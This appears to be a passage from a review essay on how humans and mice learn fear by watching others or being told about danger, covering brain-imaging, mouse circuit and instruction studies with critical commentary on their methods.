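In *A Brain-To-Brain Mechanism for Social Transmission of Threat Learning*, Pan, Vinding and colleagues (2023) studied how an observer learns about a threat from the filmed reactions of a stranger they never meet. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce and tracks brain activity on a much finer timescale than fMRI. The researchers recorded a demonstrator's brain activity while filming the demonstrator's defensive reactions, and later recorded an observer's brain activity during the film. They then measured how closely each pair's recordings matched, which they call brain-to-brain coupling.

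Stronger coupling in a circuit that included the insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex predicted that the observer would later learn more, and it predicted this best when a threat to the demonstrator was imminent. Some coupling is unavoidable, because both people were looking at the same cues in the same order. The link with later learning is more interesting, but attention could explain it, since an attentive observer will probably both follow the film more closely and learn more from it. Pan and colleagues think that shared attention and emotion are the likely cause. The coupling also depended on how observers saw their own social status relative to the demonstrator's, so observers may not all learn equally well from the same reaction.

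*Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* offers firmer evidence because it manipulated observers' empathy instead of only measuring it. The researchers asked some volunteers to increase their empathy for a demonstrator receiving shocks, asked others to reduce it, and gave a third group no instructions. In a later test, the volunteers asked to increase their empathy showed the strongest learning, as measured by skin conductance. An observer's emotional response to the victim therefore contributes to learning, and a person who feels little for the victim may learn less about the danger.

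In a doctoral thesis at Poland's Nencki Institute, Szczepanik (2022) found no difference between learning from a friend's pain and learning from a stranger's, although people might be expected to learn more from a friend if empathy matters. This independent work is useful because Andreas Olsson or Jan Haaker is an author of every scanning study described above except the one on pain cues. Szczepanik also found that observers' bodily responses depended on declarative learning, meaning knowledge they could put into words. The patient SP could state the rule and still did not sweat, so knowing it is not enough to produce a bodily response, but it may be necessary for people who learn by watching. A bystander who saw an accident but could not say what had caused it might therefore come away with no useful fear.

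### Watching first and suffering later

Albert and colleagues tested whether watching someone else suffer a harm changes how people learn when they later suffer it themselves. The harm was breathlessness, which they produced by making people inhale through a device that resists airflow. Of their 74 volunteers, one group watched a film in which a demonstrator became short of breath after one of two shapes appeared and reacted anxiously, moving a hand towards his chest and throat. A second group saw him notice the breathlessness and carry on calmly. A third saw the shapes on a screen in front of an empty chair.

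Both groups that had seen the demonstrator, rather than an empty chair, learned which shape came before the breathlessness. So observers can learn what a cue predicts without seeing fear, if they can see the harm itself.

Then all three groups experienced the breathlessness themselves, on nine of the 12 occasions when the danger shape appeared, and all three learned to fear the shape. The film made a difference only to how strongly people startled, which the researchers measured by playing sudden bursts of noise and recording how hard people blinked, since frightened people startle more. During this phase, only those who had watched the anxious demonstrator blinked harder when they saw the danger shape than when they saw the safe one. Albert and colleagues had not predicted this and call it preliminary. With a harm this mild, people learn so quickly from their own experience that a film can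 add little. Watching should help mainly by sparing people the first bad experience, but the researchers could not measure that because nobody could avoid the danger shape.

### From fear to avoidance

Fear protects observers only if it changes what they do. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, an online study by Madeleine Mueller and colleagues (2024), tested this by giving 89 people a choice of routes. On the first day they watched a film of a man in headphones, who reacted to an unpleasant sound four of the six times he saw a doorbell of one colour and never when he saw one of another colour. Afterwards they rated the first doorbell as more frightening and more uncomfortable to look at. On the second day the researchers warned them that they might hear an unpleasant sound too, and showed them clips of the film as a reminder.

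The volunteers then played a game in which they crossed an eight-by-eight grid of tiles, one click at a time, and passed through a fence by one of two doors. One door had the danger doorbell and the other had the safe one, but going through the safe door took at least one more click. They played 20 rounds, and the sound never played.

In the first round, 51.7% of the players took the safe door, 31.5% took the danger door, 15.7% tried both and 1.1% went for the fence. Over all 20 rounds, six people never avoided the danger door and 13 always did. Everyone had seen the film before playing, so there is no baseline. But without the film, the shorter route should have drawn most people to the danger door, so the film probably changed their choices. People took the danger door more often when the route was longer to begin with. Players who found the danger doorbell much more uncomfortable than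 the safe one avoided it more, but players' ratings of fear and physical arousal did not predict their choices.

Nearly half of the players tried the danger door in the first round, but the worst they expected was an unpleasant noise, and saving a click may well be worth that risk. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if they had seen someone die at the door, and the same limit applies to every study that uses shocks, heat or breathlessness. The 13 players who always took the safe door never found out that the other one was silent. They made a few unnecessary clicks, but the same habit would have kept them alive if the door had been deadly.

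A fear learned from others can also mislead people. Lindström and colleagues (2019) found that such learning can help or hinder later decisions about how to avoid a threat. In a short conference paper, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025) studied the brains of 44 people to find out why. The volunteers watched a film of a demonstrator who sometimes received a shock after one cue and never after another. They then made decisions involving the same two cues and could get shocks themselves. For half of them, the cue that had been dangerous in the film was still the more dangerous one, while for the other half, the previously safe cue was now more likely to bring a shock. The first group made better choices than the second, but this difference did not appear when people had seen the cues beforehand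 without a demonstrator.

The best model of the volunteers' choices used a weighted average of two estimates of each cue's danger, one from the film and one from their own shocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's estimates from the film are 0.8 for blue and 0.1 for yellow, while those from their own shocks are 0.2 for blue and 0.6 for yellow. If the film and the shocks count equally, the averages are 0.50 for blue and 0.35 for yellow, so the person wrongly picks yellow. If the film counts for only a fifth, the averages are 0.32 for blue and 0.50 for yellow, and the person picks blue. Giving the film a heavy weight helps when the film is right and does the most harm when circumstances have changed since it was made.

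Activity in the PAG, where naltrexone had kept the response to a stranger's shocks from fading, followed the prediction errors that volunteers made while watching the demonstrator. The more closely it did so in a given person, the more weight that person later gave to the film. The correlation was 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people. Halfway through the decisions, when the volunteers had their own shocks to learn from, the researchers swapped the two cues' chances of a shock, and after that the film's influence on people's performance faded.

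## Mice that watched other mice being shocked

Experiments on mice, unlike brain scans of people, can show which brain regions are necessary for observational fear learning. Researchers can switch off a region for a whole session, or a single connection for a few seconds, and see whether the mouse still learns. They can also control what the observer has experienced beforehand. Every adult volunteer has felt pain, but a laboratory mouse may never have felt an electric shock, so mice can help show whether observers must have felt pain themselves to learn from another's.

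### Freezing beside a companion

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Observational fear learning involves affective pain system and Cav1.2 Ca2+ channels*, put two male mice in neighbouring chambers with a clear plastic wall between them. The demonstrator received repeated shocks through the floor. The observer, which had never been shocked, froze as it watched. When the researchers put the observer back in its own chamber alone a day later, it froze again, but it did not freeze in an unfamiliar chamber. It had learned to fear the place where it had watched.

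It is odd for a mouse to fear the chamber it watched from, because the shocks happened next door. The memory seems to improve as it gets older. Terranova, Yokose and colleagues (2023), in *Systems consolidation induces multiple memory engrams for a flexible recall strategy*, found that male mice with a recent memory of watching another mouse being shocked showed fear only in the chamber they had watched from, while those with an older memory also showed fear in the chamber where the shocks happened. Recalling the recent memory required the dorsal hippocampus, a region that helps animals remember places. Recalling the older one required a path from the medial prefrontal cortex to the basolateral amygdala (BLA).

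In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, an opaque wall greatly reduced the observers' freezing but didn't eliminate it, so they must also have heard or smelled the demonstrator's distress. Observers froze more when the demonstrator was a sibling, both while watching and a day later. Familiarity is a more likely explanation for this than shared genes, because the mice came from an inbred strain whose members are all almost genetically identical.

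The results from mating partners support this. Males that had lived with a female for one week, or for four to five weeks, froze no more when she was shocked than other males did when an unfamiliar female was shocked. Males that had lived with their partner for ten weeks or longer froze more. The two groups of these longer-paired males had only 7 to 12 mice each, but both showed the effect, and freezing increased with time spent together.

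### Two kinds of pain

Jeon and colleagues then injected lidocaine, an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing, into parts of the observer's brain eight minutes before the session. Pain signals reach the cortex through two systems in the thalamus. The sensory system registers the location and strength of pain, while the affective system makes it unpleasant. The affective system runs through the parafascicular and mediodorsal nuclei to the ACC.

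Silencing the ACC or either of the two affective nuclei reduced observers' freezing during the shocks and a day later. Silencing the sensory nuclei reduced mice's reactions to their own pain but not observers' freezing, which makes sense because an observer has no injury to locate.

Silencing the ACC just before the test on the second day had no effect, whereas silencing the lateral amygdala, part of the BLA, reduced freezing on either day. The ACC therefore seems to help form the memory but not store it. Silencing the ACC did not impair learning in mice that received the shocks themselves.

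In seven mice, the researchers recorded electrical activity in the ACC and the lateral amygdala simultaneously. Before the first shock, activity in the two regions was not synchronised. After the last one, both showed a strong theta rhythm (about six cycles a second), and the rhythms had become synchronised. The correlation between them rose from 0.01 to 0.22. The regions may have synchronised because they were exchanging information, or because both were responding to a third region. Hee-Sup Shin, who helped design the experiment, later acknowledged in a review with Sehoon Keum, *Neural Basis of Observational Fear Learning* (2019), that the role of this synchrony in learning was still unknown.

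A genetic experiment gave more direct evidence. The researchers deleted the gene for Cav1.2 in the ACC alone. Cav1.2 is a channel that lets calcium into neurons and affects how readily they fire. Mice without it froze less than control mice both while watching a demonstrator and the next day, but their fear of predators and their learning from their own shocks were normal. They also reacted less to their own lasting pain from injections of formalin and acetic acid. Jeon and colleagues do not know whether Cav1.2 plays a special role, because deleting it may simply have made the whole ACC less excitable.

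### A cue, a cage mate and an empty chamber

Because this experiment had no tone or light, observers could learn only that a place was bad. Allsop, Wichmann and colleagues (2018), in *Corticoamygdala transfer of socially-derived information gates observational learning*, added a danger cue, a tone and a light that came on together for 20 seconds. Ten seconds in, the demonstrator received a two-second shock. The observer, the demonstrator's cage mate, could see, hear and smell it through a clear divider with holes. It watched 30 of these pairings. The next day the observer sat on the shock floor while the cue came on without any shocks, and the researchers measured how much more it froze during the cue than in the 20 seconds before.

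Before watching, the observers in the main group explored the shock floor for five minutes, received a single shock without warning and moved straight to the safe side of the chamber. The cue was not present, so they experienced cue and shock together only by watching. Four comparison groups helped show what these mice had learned.

| Group | Own shock first? | What it witnessed | Froze at the cue while watching? | Froze at the cue next day? |
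|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced observers (7 mice) | Yes | Cue with shock to a cage mate | Yes | Yes |
| Experienced, unpaired (5) | Yes | Cue and shocks to a cage mate at separate times | No | No |
| Experienced, solo (6) | Yes | Cue with shock to an empty chamber | No | No |
| Naive observers (7) | No | Cue with shock to a cage mate | Yes | Not reliably |
| Naive, solo (4) | No | Cue with shock to an empty chamber | No | No |

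Only mice that witnessed a cage mate's distress together with the cue learned to fear the cue. The experienced solo mice had received the same shock but did not freeze at the tone, so a recent shock was not enough to cause the freezing. Witnessing distress was not enough either, because the unpaired group had witnessed plenty of it and did not freeze at the cue. Other experienced observers froze at the cue in a chamber they had never visited, so their fear did not depend on the place.

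### From the ACC to the amygdala

Allsop and colleagues next recorded single neurons in mice that had received the preliminary shock. For each neuron whose response to the cue changed during the session, they estimated the trial on which the change began. On average, ACC neurons changed earlier than BLA neurons.

Among the ACC neurons that responded to the cue, 41% changed their response during the session when the cue predicted the shock, and 36% did so when it predicted nothing. In the BLA the figures were 38% and 5%. The ACC's background firing also shifted as the demonstrator suffered. The researchers had first hypothesized that the ACC learns the meaning of the cue and then passes it on, but they revised this. In their new account, the ACC registers the demonstrator's distress and becomes more responsive to whatever is happening at the time. It sends this information to the BLA, which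 links the distress to the cue.

To test whether the path from the ACC to the BLA is necessary, they gave ACC neurons a gene for a protein that silences them under yellow light. They placed optical fibres above the BLA so that the light would silence only the connections ACC neurons make there. Of the 98 BLA neurons they recorded, 44% responded to the cue with the light off and 29% with it on.

Seven mice had the path silenced during every cue while they watched the demonstrator, and they froze as much as 12 control mice. A day later, with the path working again, they froze less at the cue than the controls did (p = 0.029). Silencing the path only on the second day had no effect. The mice needed the path to acquire the fear but not to express it. Silencing the path during first-hand conditioning made no detectable difference.

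With 7 to 12 mice in a group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest contribution to first-hand learning. Keum and Shin also point out that the mice froze a good deal on the test day even before the cue came on, which makes the effect on their memory of the cue harder to interpret. All the mice had already been shocked, so the experiment cannot show how a naive mouse would learn the same lesson.

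### Does the observer need a shock of its own?

The naive observers seemed frightened while they watched. But the shock came in the middle of the cue, and the researchers scored freezing over the whole 20 seconds, so these mice may have been reacting to their cage mate rather than to the cue. The next day they did not freeze significantly more than naive mice that had watched an empty chamber. They also did not avoid the shock floor, though they had seen 30 shocks delivered there.

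This suggests, but does not strongly show, that naive mice cannot learn. The comparison involved seven observers and four controls. For the second day, Allsop and colleagues list significant differences between the experienced observers and the other two groups that had received a shock, but none between experienced and naive observers. Earlier findings are also mixed. Allsop and colleagues cite six studies in which rodents reacted to or learned from others' distress without any experience of their own, and five that found such experience necessary. Jeon's mice fit the first group, since they had never been shocked and still showed fear a day later. But they had learned to fear a place, which may be easier than picking out a cue. Keum and Shin describe an experiment in which only rats that had been shocked before froze when they watched another rat being shocked.

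Allsop and colleagues suggest that whether an observer needs first-hand experience depends on the kind of harm. A naive mouse can't see a foot shock, so its cage mate seems to leap and squeal for no reason. A mouse that has been shocked on the same floor can work out the cause. In another of their experiments, naive mice watched an aggressive mouse of a larger strain attack a cage mate, twice for three minutes each time. Control mice later avoided the attacker, although it had never touched them, but mice with the ACC-to-BLA path silenced did not. So an observer may not need to have suffered a harm itself if it can see the source.

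Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, thirty pairings would bring associative strength, V, to about 79% of its ceiling, λ, even if watching lowered the learning rate, α, to 0.05. A slow learning rate is therefore an unlikely reason for the naive mice's poor memory of the cue. More likely, another mouse's distress supported only a low ceiling until the observer had been shocked itself and could connect that distress with its own pain. But the results would be the same if naive mice failed to connect the distress with the cue.

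Another possibility is that the demonstrator's distress reminds an experienced observer of its own shock. Terranova, Yokose and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this in *Hippocampal-Amygdala Memory Circuits Govern Experience-Dependent Observational Fear*. They traced a mouse's memory of an earlier fearful experience to particular BLA neurons, known as engram cells, which the dorsal hippocampus helps to establish. When the mouse later watched a familiar demonstrator in a similar situation, neurons in the ventral hippocampus responded and reactivated those cells, and the observer became afraid. The ACC was not involved. Knobloch and colleagues report that observational learning involves the hippocampus in people too.

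The experiment that silenced the ACC-to-BLA path also used mice that had been shocked before. Silencing the path affected only their fear of the cue the next day, not how much they froze while watching. This is compatible with the previous result if an experienced mouse can become afraid through its hippocampus but still needs the ACC to learn which cue to fear.

If a large part of an experienced observer's fear comes from its own memory of being shocked, it mainly learns from the demonstrator when and where to expect a harm it already knows. That lesson is valuable, and one mild shock does little harm, but an observer cannot safely experience a lethal harm first. The observers in these experiments had felt the same kind of shock as the demonstrator, so the results do not show whether mild pain of one kind prepares an animal to learn about a much worse harm of another kind.

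Watching can also affect later first-hand learning. *Prior observation of fear learning enhances subsequent self-experienced fear learning* reports that mice which first watched others being conditioned later learned more strongly from their own shocks, and that the two experiences activated overlapping groups of neurons in the dorsal hippocampus. A fear too weak to show after watching might still help the observer later, if the animal survives its first direct encounter with the danger.

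### Someone else's shock in the cortex

Later experiments examined whether a mouse's cortex responds to another mouse's pain as it does to the mouse's own. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuit Discovery Reveals How Empathy Shapes Our Behavior* describes one in which a team led by Keum used miniature microscopes to record ACC neurons in male mice with no previous experience of pain. Some of the same neurons became active when the mouse received a shock and when it watched another mouse receive one. During vicarious freezing, activity across the whole population resembled the affective part of the response to the mouse's own pain, not the sensory part, which fits the lidocaine results.

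The team also found that this freezing fell when they silenced the ACC neurons that connect to the PAG, the midbrain region where people's opioids appear to dampen learning from a stranger's shocks. The ACC neurons that connect to the BLA did not regulate it, which is consistent with Allsop's finding that silencing the ACC-to-BLA path left freezing during the session unchanged. The path to the PAG may therefore produce the immediate reaction, and the path to the BLA the lasting fear of a cue. But this division is still uncertain, because Ramesh, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity*, cite an earlier experiment in which silencing the ACC-to-BLA path during the demonstrator's shocks did reduce observational fear.

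Ramesh and colleagues asked how the distress signal reaches the ACC. They recorded 391 ACC neurons in three naive male mice and found 27 that became active when the demonstrator received a shock. When they used light to silence the input from the mediodorsal thalamus, one of the two affective nuclei in Jeon's experiment, 26 of the 27 stopped responding, but the mice froze as much as before. The researchers suspect that their light reached too little of the ACC to affect behaviour.

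The neuron result is also weaker than "26 of 27" suggests. The light was always off for the first ten shocks and on for the last ten, so the neurons' responses may have faded because the shocks were repeated. The researchers also picked out the 27 by comparing each neuron's activity with shuffled data. If they used the 95th percentile as the threshold, as their plots suggest, about 20 of the 391 neurons would have passed by chance, and most of those would have failed to respond in the second half with or without the light.

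Recording and silencing experiments published in 2024 found that observing mice need the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex as well as the nearby ACC, and that neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex respond differently to observed and first-hand shocks. In one experiment, mice watched a demonstrator in two sessions and received shocks themselves in a third. A computer program could use the activity of these neurons to distinguish watching from receiving shocks, but could not tell the two watching sessions apart.

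Mice freeze more at their own shocks than at another's, so the program might only have detected how still the animal was. To check this, the researchers compared the observed shocks that produced the most freezing (72% of the time) with the first-hand shocks that produced the least (61%). The patterns of activity still differed. The prefrontal cortex thus appears to distinguish whose shock it was, while the ACC represents something that the two experiences share. An observer needs both kinds of information to treat the harm as bad without behaving as if it had been hurt itself.

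In the same experiments, the prefrontal cortex helped restrain fear. Its activity predicted when an observer was about to switch between freezing and moving. Its neurons that connect to the PAG were more active when the mouse moved, and they limited how much an observer froze, whereas the neighbouring ACC's connection to the PAG promotes freezing. Inputs from the amygdala and the hippocampus had opposite effects on freezing. While the demonstrators froze, observers spent more of the time rearing up and grooming, which makes sense for an animal that is not itself under attack and may still have time to get away.

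### Males, females and oxytocin

Most of this evidence comes from male observers. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both sexes in *Divergent Effects of Peripheral vs. Central Oxytocin Administration on Observational Fear Behavior*. Their observers moved freely around an arena while a demonstrator of the same sex received shocks inside a clear cylinder. Males froze soon after the first shocks, and females only in the later trials. Back in the arena the next day, the males froze much more than controls that had watched an unshocked demonstrator, while the females froze no more than their controls. The observers received no shocks in this procedure, so the males' freezing is further evidence that naive mice can remember a place for a day.

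The females may have forgotten, or they may have remembered without freezing. They crossed between parts of the arena more often than the males during training, and freezing is a poor measure of fear in an animal that tends to move when frightened. Fu and colleagues also measured how long the mice stayed in the corners. This rose in both sexes during the shocks but was back to normal the next day, even in the males that still froze, so neither measure fully shows what a mouse remembers.

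The results for oxytocin, a hormone that affects many social behaviours, were confusing. Blood levels rose in males that had watched shocks but not in females. A drug that blocks oxytocin, injected into the abdomen, reduced the males' freezing on both days. Oxytocin given through the nose increased signs of fear in both sexes, but when it was injected directly into the anterior insula, males froze less and females spent less time in the corners. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on sex, route and site. That may be true, but several small, noisy experiments would also produce such a pattern. The nasal results in particular need repeating, because the methods section gives two volumes for the dose, 20 microlitres per nostril in one place and 2 in another.

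### Shared pain or an alarm

Keum and Shin describe observational fear as a form of affective empathy, meaning that the observer feels something of what the demonstrator feels. They say this is true by definition, because the observer becomes afraid when it recognizes another's distress. But a signal can cause fear without any shared feeling, as a smoke alarm does. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that their observers might have found the demonstrator's reactions threatening in themselves, with no empathy involved.

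The stronger reaction to siblings and long-term partners is often taken as a sign of empathy, but the alarm account explains it nearly as well, since a mouse may be better at reading the signals of an animal it has lived with, or pay more attention to them. Allsop and colleagues also found that experienced observers spent more time with the demonstrator after the shocks ended, which could mean either that they were comforting it or that they were seeking comfort themselves.

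The recordings from the ACC are better evidence for shared pain. In the rat experiment that Keum and Shin review, many ACC neurons fired both when a rat received a shock and when it saw another rat receive one. Most of them did not respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear. If these neurons merely signalled danger, the tone should have activated them too. All of these rats had been shocked before, so seeing another rat in pain may have reminded them of their own pain. Keum's later recordings showed a similar overlap in mice with no previous pain, which largely answers that objection.

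Some signals that frighten rodents are not expressions of pain. Rats can treat the sudden silence when another rat stops moving as a sign of danger, and it is hard to see what feeling the observer would be sharing in that case. Rodents probably both share other animals' feelings and treat their behavior as a sign of danger, and the balance depends on the signal and on what the observer has already suffered.

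On both accounts, the victim has to do something the observer can detect, and for learning about lethal dangers this matters more than how the accounts differ. The demonstrators in these experiments survived every shock, so they could squeak and jump 20 or 30 times in a session. A mouse that died instantly would give its companions far less to learn from, though a rat might notice that its companion had gone quiet.

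## People who were only told about a danger

A person can learn to fear a danger just by being told about it, whereas a mouse can learn from another mouse's distress only by witnessing it. The victim need not be present or even alive, and if someone has worked out the danger in advance, there need not be a victim. Instructed fear would therefore protect people from lethal dangers with the least harm, provided it works like fear acquired from pain.

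### A threat with no shock

For *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), the psychologist Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that one stimulus meant they might get a shock and another meant they would not. The stimuli differed in colour, according to Lee's news report on the study, *Fear real and imagined*. The volunteers then saw both stimuli while in an fMRI scanner, but never received a shock.

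The left amygdala responded more strongly to the threatening stimulus than to the safe one, and the size of this response correlated with how much the volunteers sweated. The insula was also active, and Phelps and colleagues propose that it carries the idea of danger from the cortex to the amygdala. Lindström, Haaker and Olsson's modelling suggested a similar route for people who watch a stranger receive shocks.

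These volunteers already knew what a shock was, or at least what pain was, so the researchers only had to tell them when to expect it. The experiment cannot show how well a verbal warning would work on someone who had never felt anything like the harm it describes.

It also cannot show that instructed fear needs the left amygdala. Better evidence comes from people who have had part of one temporal lobe removed to control severe epilepsy. Funayama and colleagues (2001), in *A double dissociation in the affective modulation of startle in humans*, used the startle reflex to gauge fear in such patients. Patients who had lost tissue on the left startled more than usual while looking at unpleasant pictures, as healthy people do, but not while looking at a stimulus that the researchers had told them signalled a possible shock. Patients who had lost tissue on the right did the reverse. A weak startle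 reflex or general slowness after surgery cannot explain this pattern, because each group reacted normally in one of the two conditions.

Funayama and colleagues suggest that the left amygdala handles fears learned through language, as the left hemisphere handles most verbal material. The operation removes more than the amygdala, so they needed separate case studies to argue that the amygdala was responsible. Phelps and LeDoux (2005), in *Contributions of the Amygdala to Emotion Processing*, caution that years often pass between the damage and the test in such patients, and the brain may have compensated.

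### Faces too brief to see

In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Phelps compared first-hand learning, observational fear learning and instructed fear in one study, with angry faces as the cues. Afterwards they showed the volunteers the faces either long enough to be seen or with backward masking, in which another picture replaced each face so quickly that the volunteers should not have noticed it. People who had learned from their own shocks, or from watching somebody else's, responded to the danger cue in both conditions. People who had only been told about the danger responded only when they could see the face.

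Phelps described the result at a symposium covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Meet the Amygdala*, and said that observational learning "looked more like fear conditioning than instructed fear". Her scans supported this, since first-hand and observational learning involved the amygdala on both sides, while instructed fear involved mainly the left.

The most likely explanation is that the memories differ in form. A shock, whether felt or seen happening to someone else, seems to tie the bodily response to the sight of the cue, so a glimpse is enough to trigger it. A verbal warning leaves knowledge of a rule, and the viewer has to recognise the cue and recall the rule before sweating starts. Brain damage can separate the two kinds of memory. Patient SP, who had a damaged amygdala, knew the rule but did not sweat. Phelps and LeDoux describe the opposite case, in which people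 with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and an intact amygdala reacted normally to the cue but could not report what had happened.

Another possibility is that the instructed fear was weaker, so that a faint cue produced too little sweat to measure. It is also uncertain how well masking hides a picture, because most studies have used insensitive tests of what volunteers notice. This casts more doubt on whether the pictures were unseen than on the comparison between the groups, since a mask that hid them imperfectly would have helped the instructed group as well. Angry faces, like snakes, may be cues that people fear unusually readily, so a gas tap might not give the same result. If it did, someone who had seen an explosion might move away from a hissing pipe sooner than someone who had only read about the danger, who would first have to notice the hiss and remember what it meant.

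### Frightening stories about quolls

In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*, a review, describes a survey of 1,092 schoolchildren in which most said that information had contributed to a fear, from 76% for suffocation to 96% for fires. Between 6% and 70% mentioned a bad experience of their own, so many children must have given more than one cause. Other surveys found that information had much less influence. Fewer than 10% of 50 people with a fear of heights mentioned it, and only 3% of 128 students afraid of injections thought it the main cause.

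A study of the fear of dogs suggests why the figures are hard to interpret. People who feared dogs and people who did not were about equally likely to remember their parents' warnings. Nearly every child presumably hears that dogs bite, and most do not develop a phobia, so many people who fear dogs may remember a warning that did not cause their fear.

Andy Field and colleagues got round this problem by telling children about animals they had never heard of. These were Australian marsupials such as the quoll, a spotted carnivore about the size of a cat, and the quokka, a small relative of the kangaroo. In a typical experiment, a child of six to nine heard a frightening story about one animal, a pleasant story about another and nothing about a third. The two stories had the same length and matching content, and differed only in tone. To separate the effect of the story from the appeal of the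 animal, *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses*, for example, used the quokka as the pleasant animal for 80 children and the quoll for another 80.

The frightening stories changed both children's beliefs about the animal and their behavior. The children took longer to put a hand into a box that supposedly held it, and in one small experiment their hearts beat faster as they approached. Field and colleagues followed up some children and found that the difference in beliefs was still there six months later. Their evidence on avoidance comes from tests made soon after the story, so a child might still call quolls dangerous months after losing any reluctance to touch one.

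Being told about a danger probably has no larger an effect than watching someone react to it. In *Effect of Vicarious Fear Learning on Children's Heart Rate Responses*, 44 children saw pictures of unfamiliar animals, either alone or next to scared or happy faces. They took 5.8 seconds on average to approach the box of the animal they had seen with a scared face and 4.6 seconds to approach the box of the animal they had seen alone. Nine children refused to go near the scared-face animal's box, compared with seven for the box of the animal seen alone.

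### When words and shocks disagree

People who hear a warning often have some experience of their own, and the two may conflict. Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, created that conflict experimentally. Their volunteers saw photographs of two angry men. One face preceded a mild shock on a third of its appearances, and the other never did. The faces swapped roles every 20 trials, three times in all. The researchers told 30 volunteers the rule at the start and announced every swap, while another 38 had to work out both from the shocks.

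In the instructed group, sweating moved from one face to the other straight after each announcement, before any shock had confirmed it. To measure how completely it moved, Atlas and colleagues added a step to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. At the announcement, the expected harm V of each face changes like this:

V(A) ← ρV(B) + (1 − ρ)V(A)

V(B) ← ρV(A) + (1 − ρ)V(B)

Both lines use the values from before the announcement. If ρ (rho) is 0, the announcement changes nothing, and if it is 1, the faces swap values completely. The best-fitting ρ for the instructed group was 0.943.

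Suppose, with invented starting values, that V is 0.60 for face A and 0.10 for face B. The announcement lowers A to 0.13 and raises B to 0.57. The uninstructed volunteers had a learning rate of only 0.042, and at that rate B would need about 17 shocks in a row to rise as much as it did after the one-sentence announcement. When the researchers fitted the rule to each person separately, the average ρ was lower, at 0.69, and varied a lot. Individual estimates are noisy, but some volunteers probably kept part of the old fear.

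In the scans, the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards and punishments, changed its response as soon as the researchers announced a swap. So did the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and tracks how good or bad an expected outcome is. These changes were larger in people whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that helps to keep rules in mind, had responded more to the announcements. The amygdala, however, kept responding to the face that used to signal shocks, and its response changed only as new shocks arrived, much as in people who had heard nothing. Amygdala responses were slowest to change in the people whose sweating followed the announcements least.

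The amygdala did respond to words in the 2001 experiment, but Atlas and colleagues point out that those volunteers never received a shock. The amygdala may respond to a verbal threat when there is no real harm to learn from, and follow the harm when there is. Atlas and colleagues also suggest that it may track associability, the changing learning rate of the hybrid rule, which depends on how reliably a cue has predicted harm. A person may have to experience the outcomes to learn how reliable a cue is.

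The amygdala result is less secure than the sweating result. In the moments around each announcement, activity in a cluster in the right amygdala did not change, but the effect was not significant across the whole region. The main analyses also covered only the 20 people in each group who had clearly learned the difference between the faces before the first swap, though the full sample gave similar results. The volunteers had also set the shock themselves at "not quite painful", so the announcements had to override the fear of only a mild shock.

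### Telling people that the danger is over

Each time the volunteers heard that the faces had swapped roles, they learned that one had become safe, and they sweated less when they saw it. Gaëtan Mertens and colleagues found the same thing in a preregistered study of 102 people. They wanted to learn whether more people acquire a laboratory fear when they know the rule beforehand (Mertens, Boddez and colleagues, 2020, *Human fear conditioning depends on stimulus contingency instructions*). The published version, *Human fear conditioning is moderated by stimulus contingency instructions* (2021), reports that the instructions mattered and that telling people the cues had changed places reversed their responses immediately.

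So words can turn off a mild fear, at least for a time, but they seem less able to get rid of it. Mertens, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *Fear expression and return of fear following threat instruction*, found that a verbal threat immediately produced fear on every measure they used, and that later safety information did not completely override it. They then tested reinstatement, in which an unexpected harm revives a fear that has faded through extinction. The fear returned to the same extent whether volunteers had felt a shock after the cue or had only been told to expect one.

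Physically removing a danger does not permanently end the fear of it either. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* describes an experiment in which researchers detached the shock electrode and later put it back. The volunteers' fear then had to fade all over again, and it did not fade completely. Their fear may have been reasonable, since someone who has heard that the shocks are over and then sees the experimenter reattach the electrode has reason to doubt what they heard.

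The cue also matters. Atlas and colleagues used angry faces partly because earlier work had found that verbal instructions are worse at extinguishing fear of such cues than fear of neutral ones. *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning* (Mertens, Boddez and colleagues, 2018) examines how the effect of an instruction depends on the cue, the person, the setting and the way researchers measure fear. Different measures can give different results for the same person at the same moment, so someone may say the fear has gone while the strength of their blink still indicates fear.

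Another kind of instruction does seem to affect the amygdala. Phelps asked volunteers to rethink how an unpleasant stimulus made them feel, and their amygdala responses fell while parts of the prefrontal cortex became more active, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning to Fear*. Those volunteers were working on their own reaction, whereas Atlas's had been told a fact about the world, and the difference may matter to therapists. Duits, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing effects of contingency instructions on fear acquisition and extinction*, found that patients with anxiety disorders, like healthy people, distinguished danger cues from safe ones better after being told which was which. They think similar explanations might improve exposure therapy in the short term, but leave open whether the benefit lasts.

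### What a shock adds to a warning

*Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter* tested whether receiving a real shock adds to the fear that a warning already produces. The researchers showed 32 volunteers three abstract patterns and told them that two would bring shocks, but only one did. The other came with a harmless placeholder, and the volunteers had an explanation for the missing shock that gave them no reason to doubt the warning. In a later test, when they expected real shocks after both patterns, they sweated about equally at each and rated a shock as equally likely. They did report more fear of the pattern that had come with real shocks, at least at first.

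This evidence suggests that first-hand experience increases how afraid people feel more than how strongly they expect harm. The placeholder complicates the comparison, because it may have made volunteers imagine the shock each time it appeared, and imagining a harm can sustain fear of it. The volunteers had also felt real shocks after the other pattern, so they knew exactly what they were afraid of, unlike people who have only heard about a tsunami.

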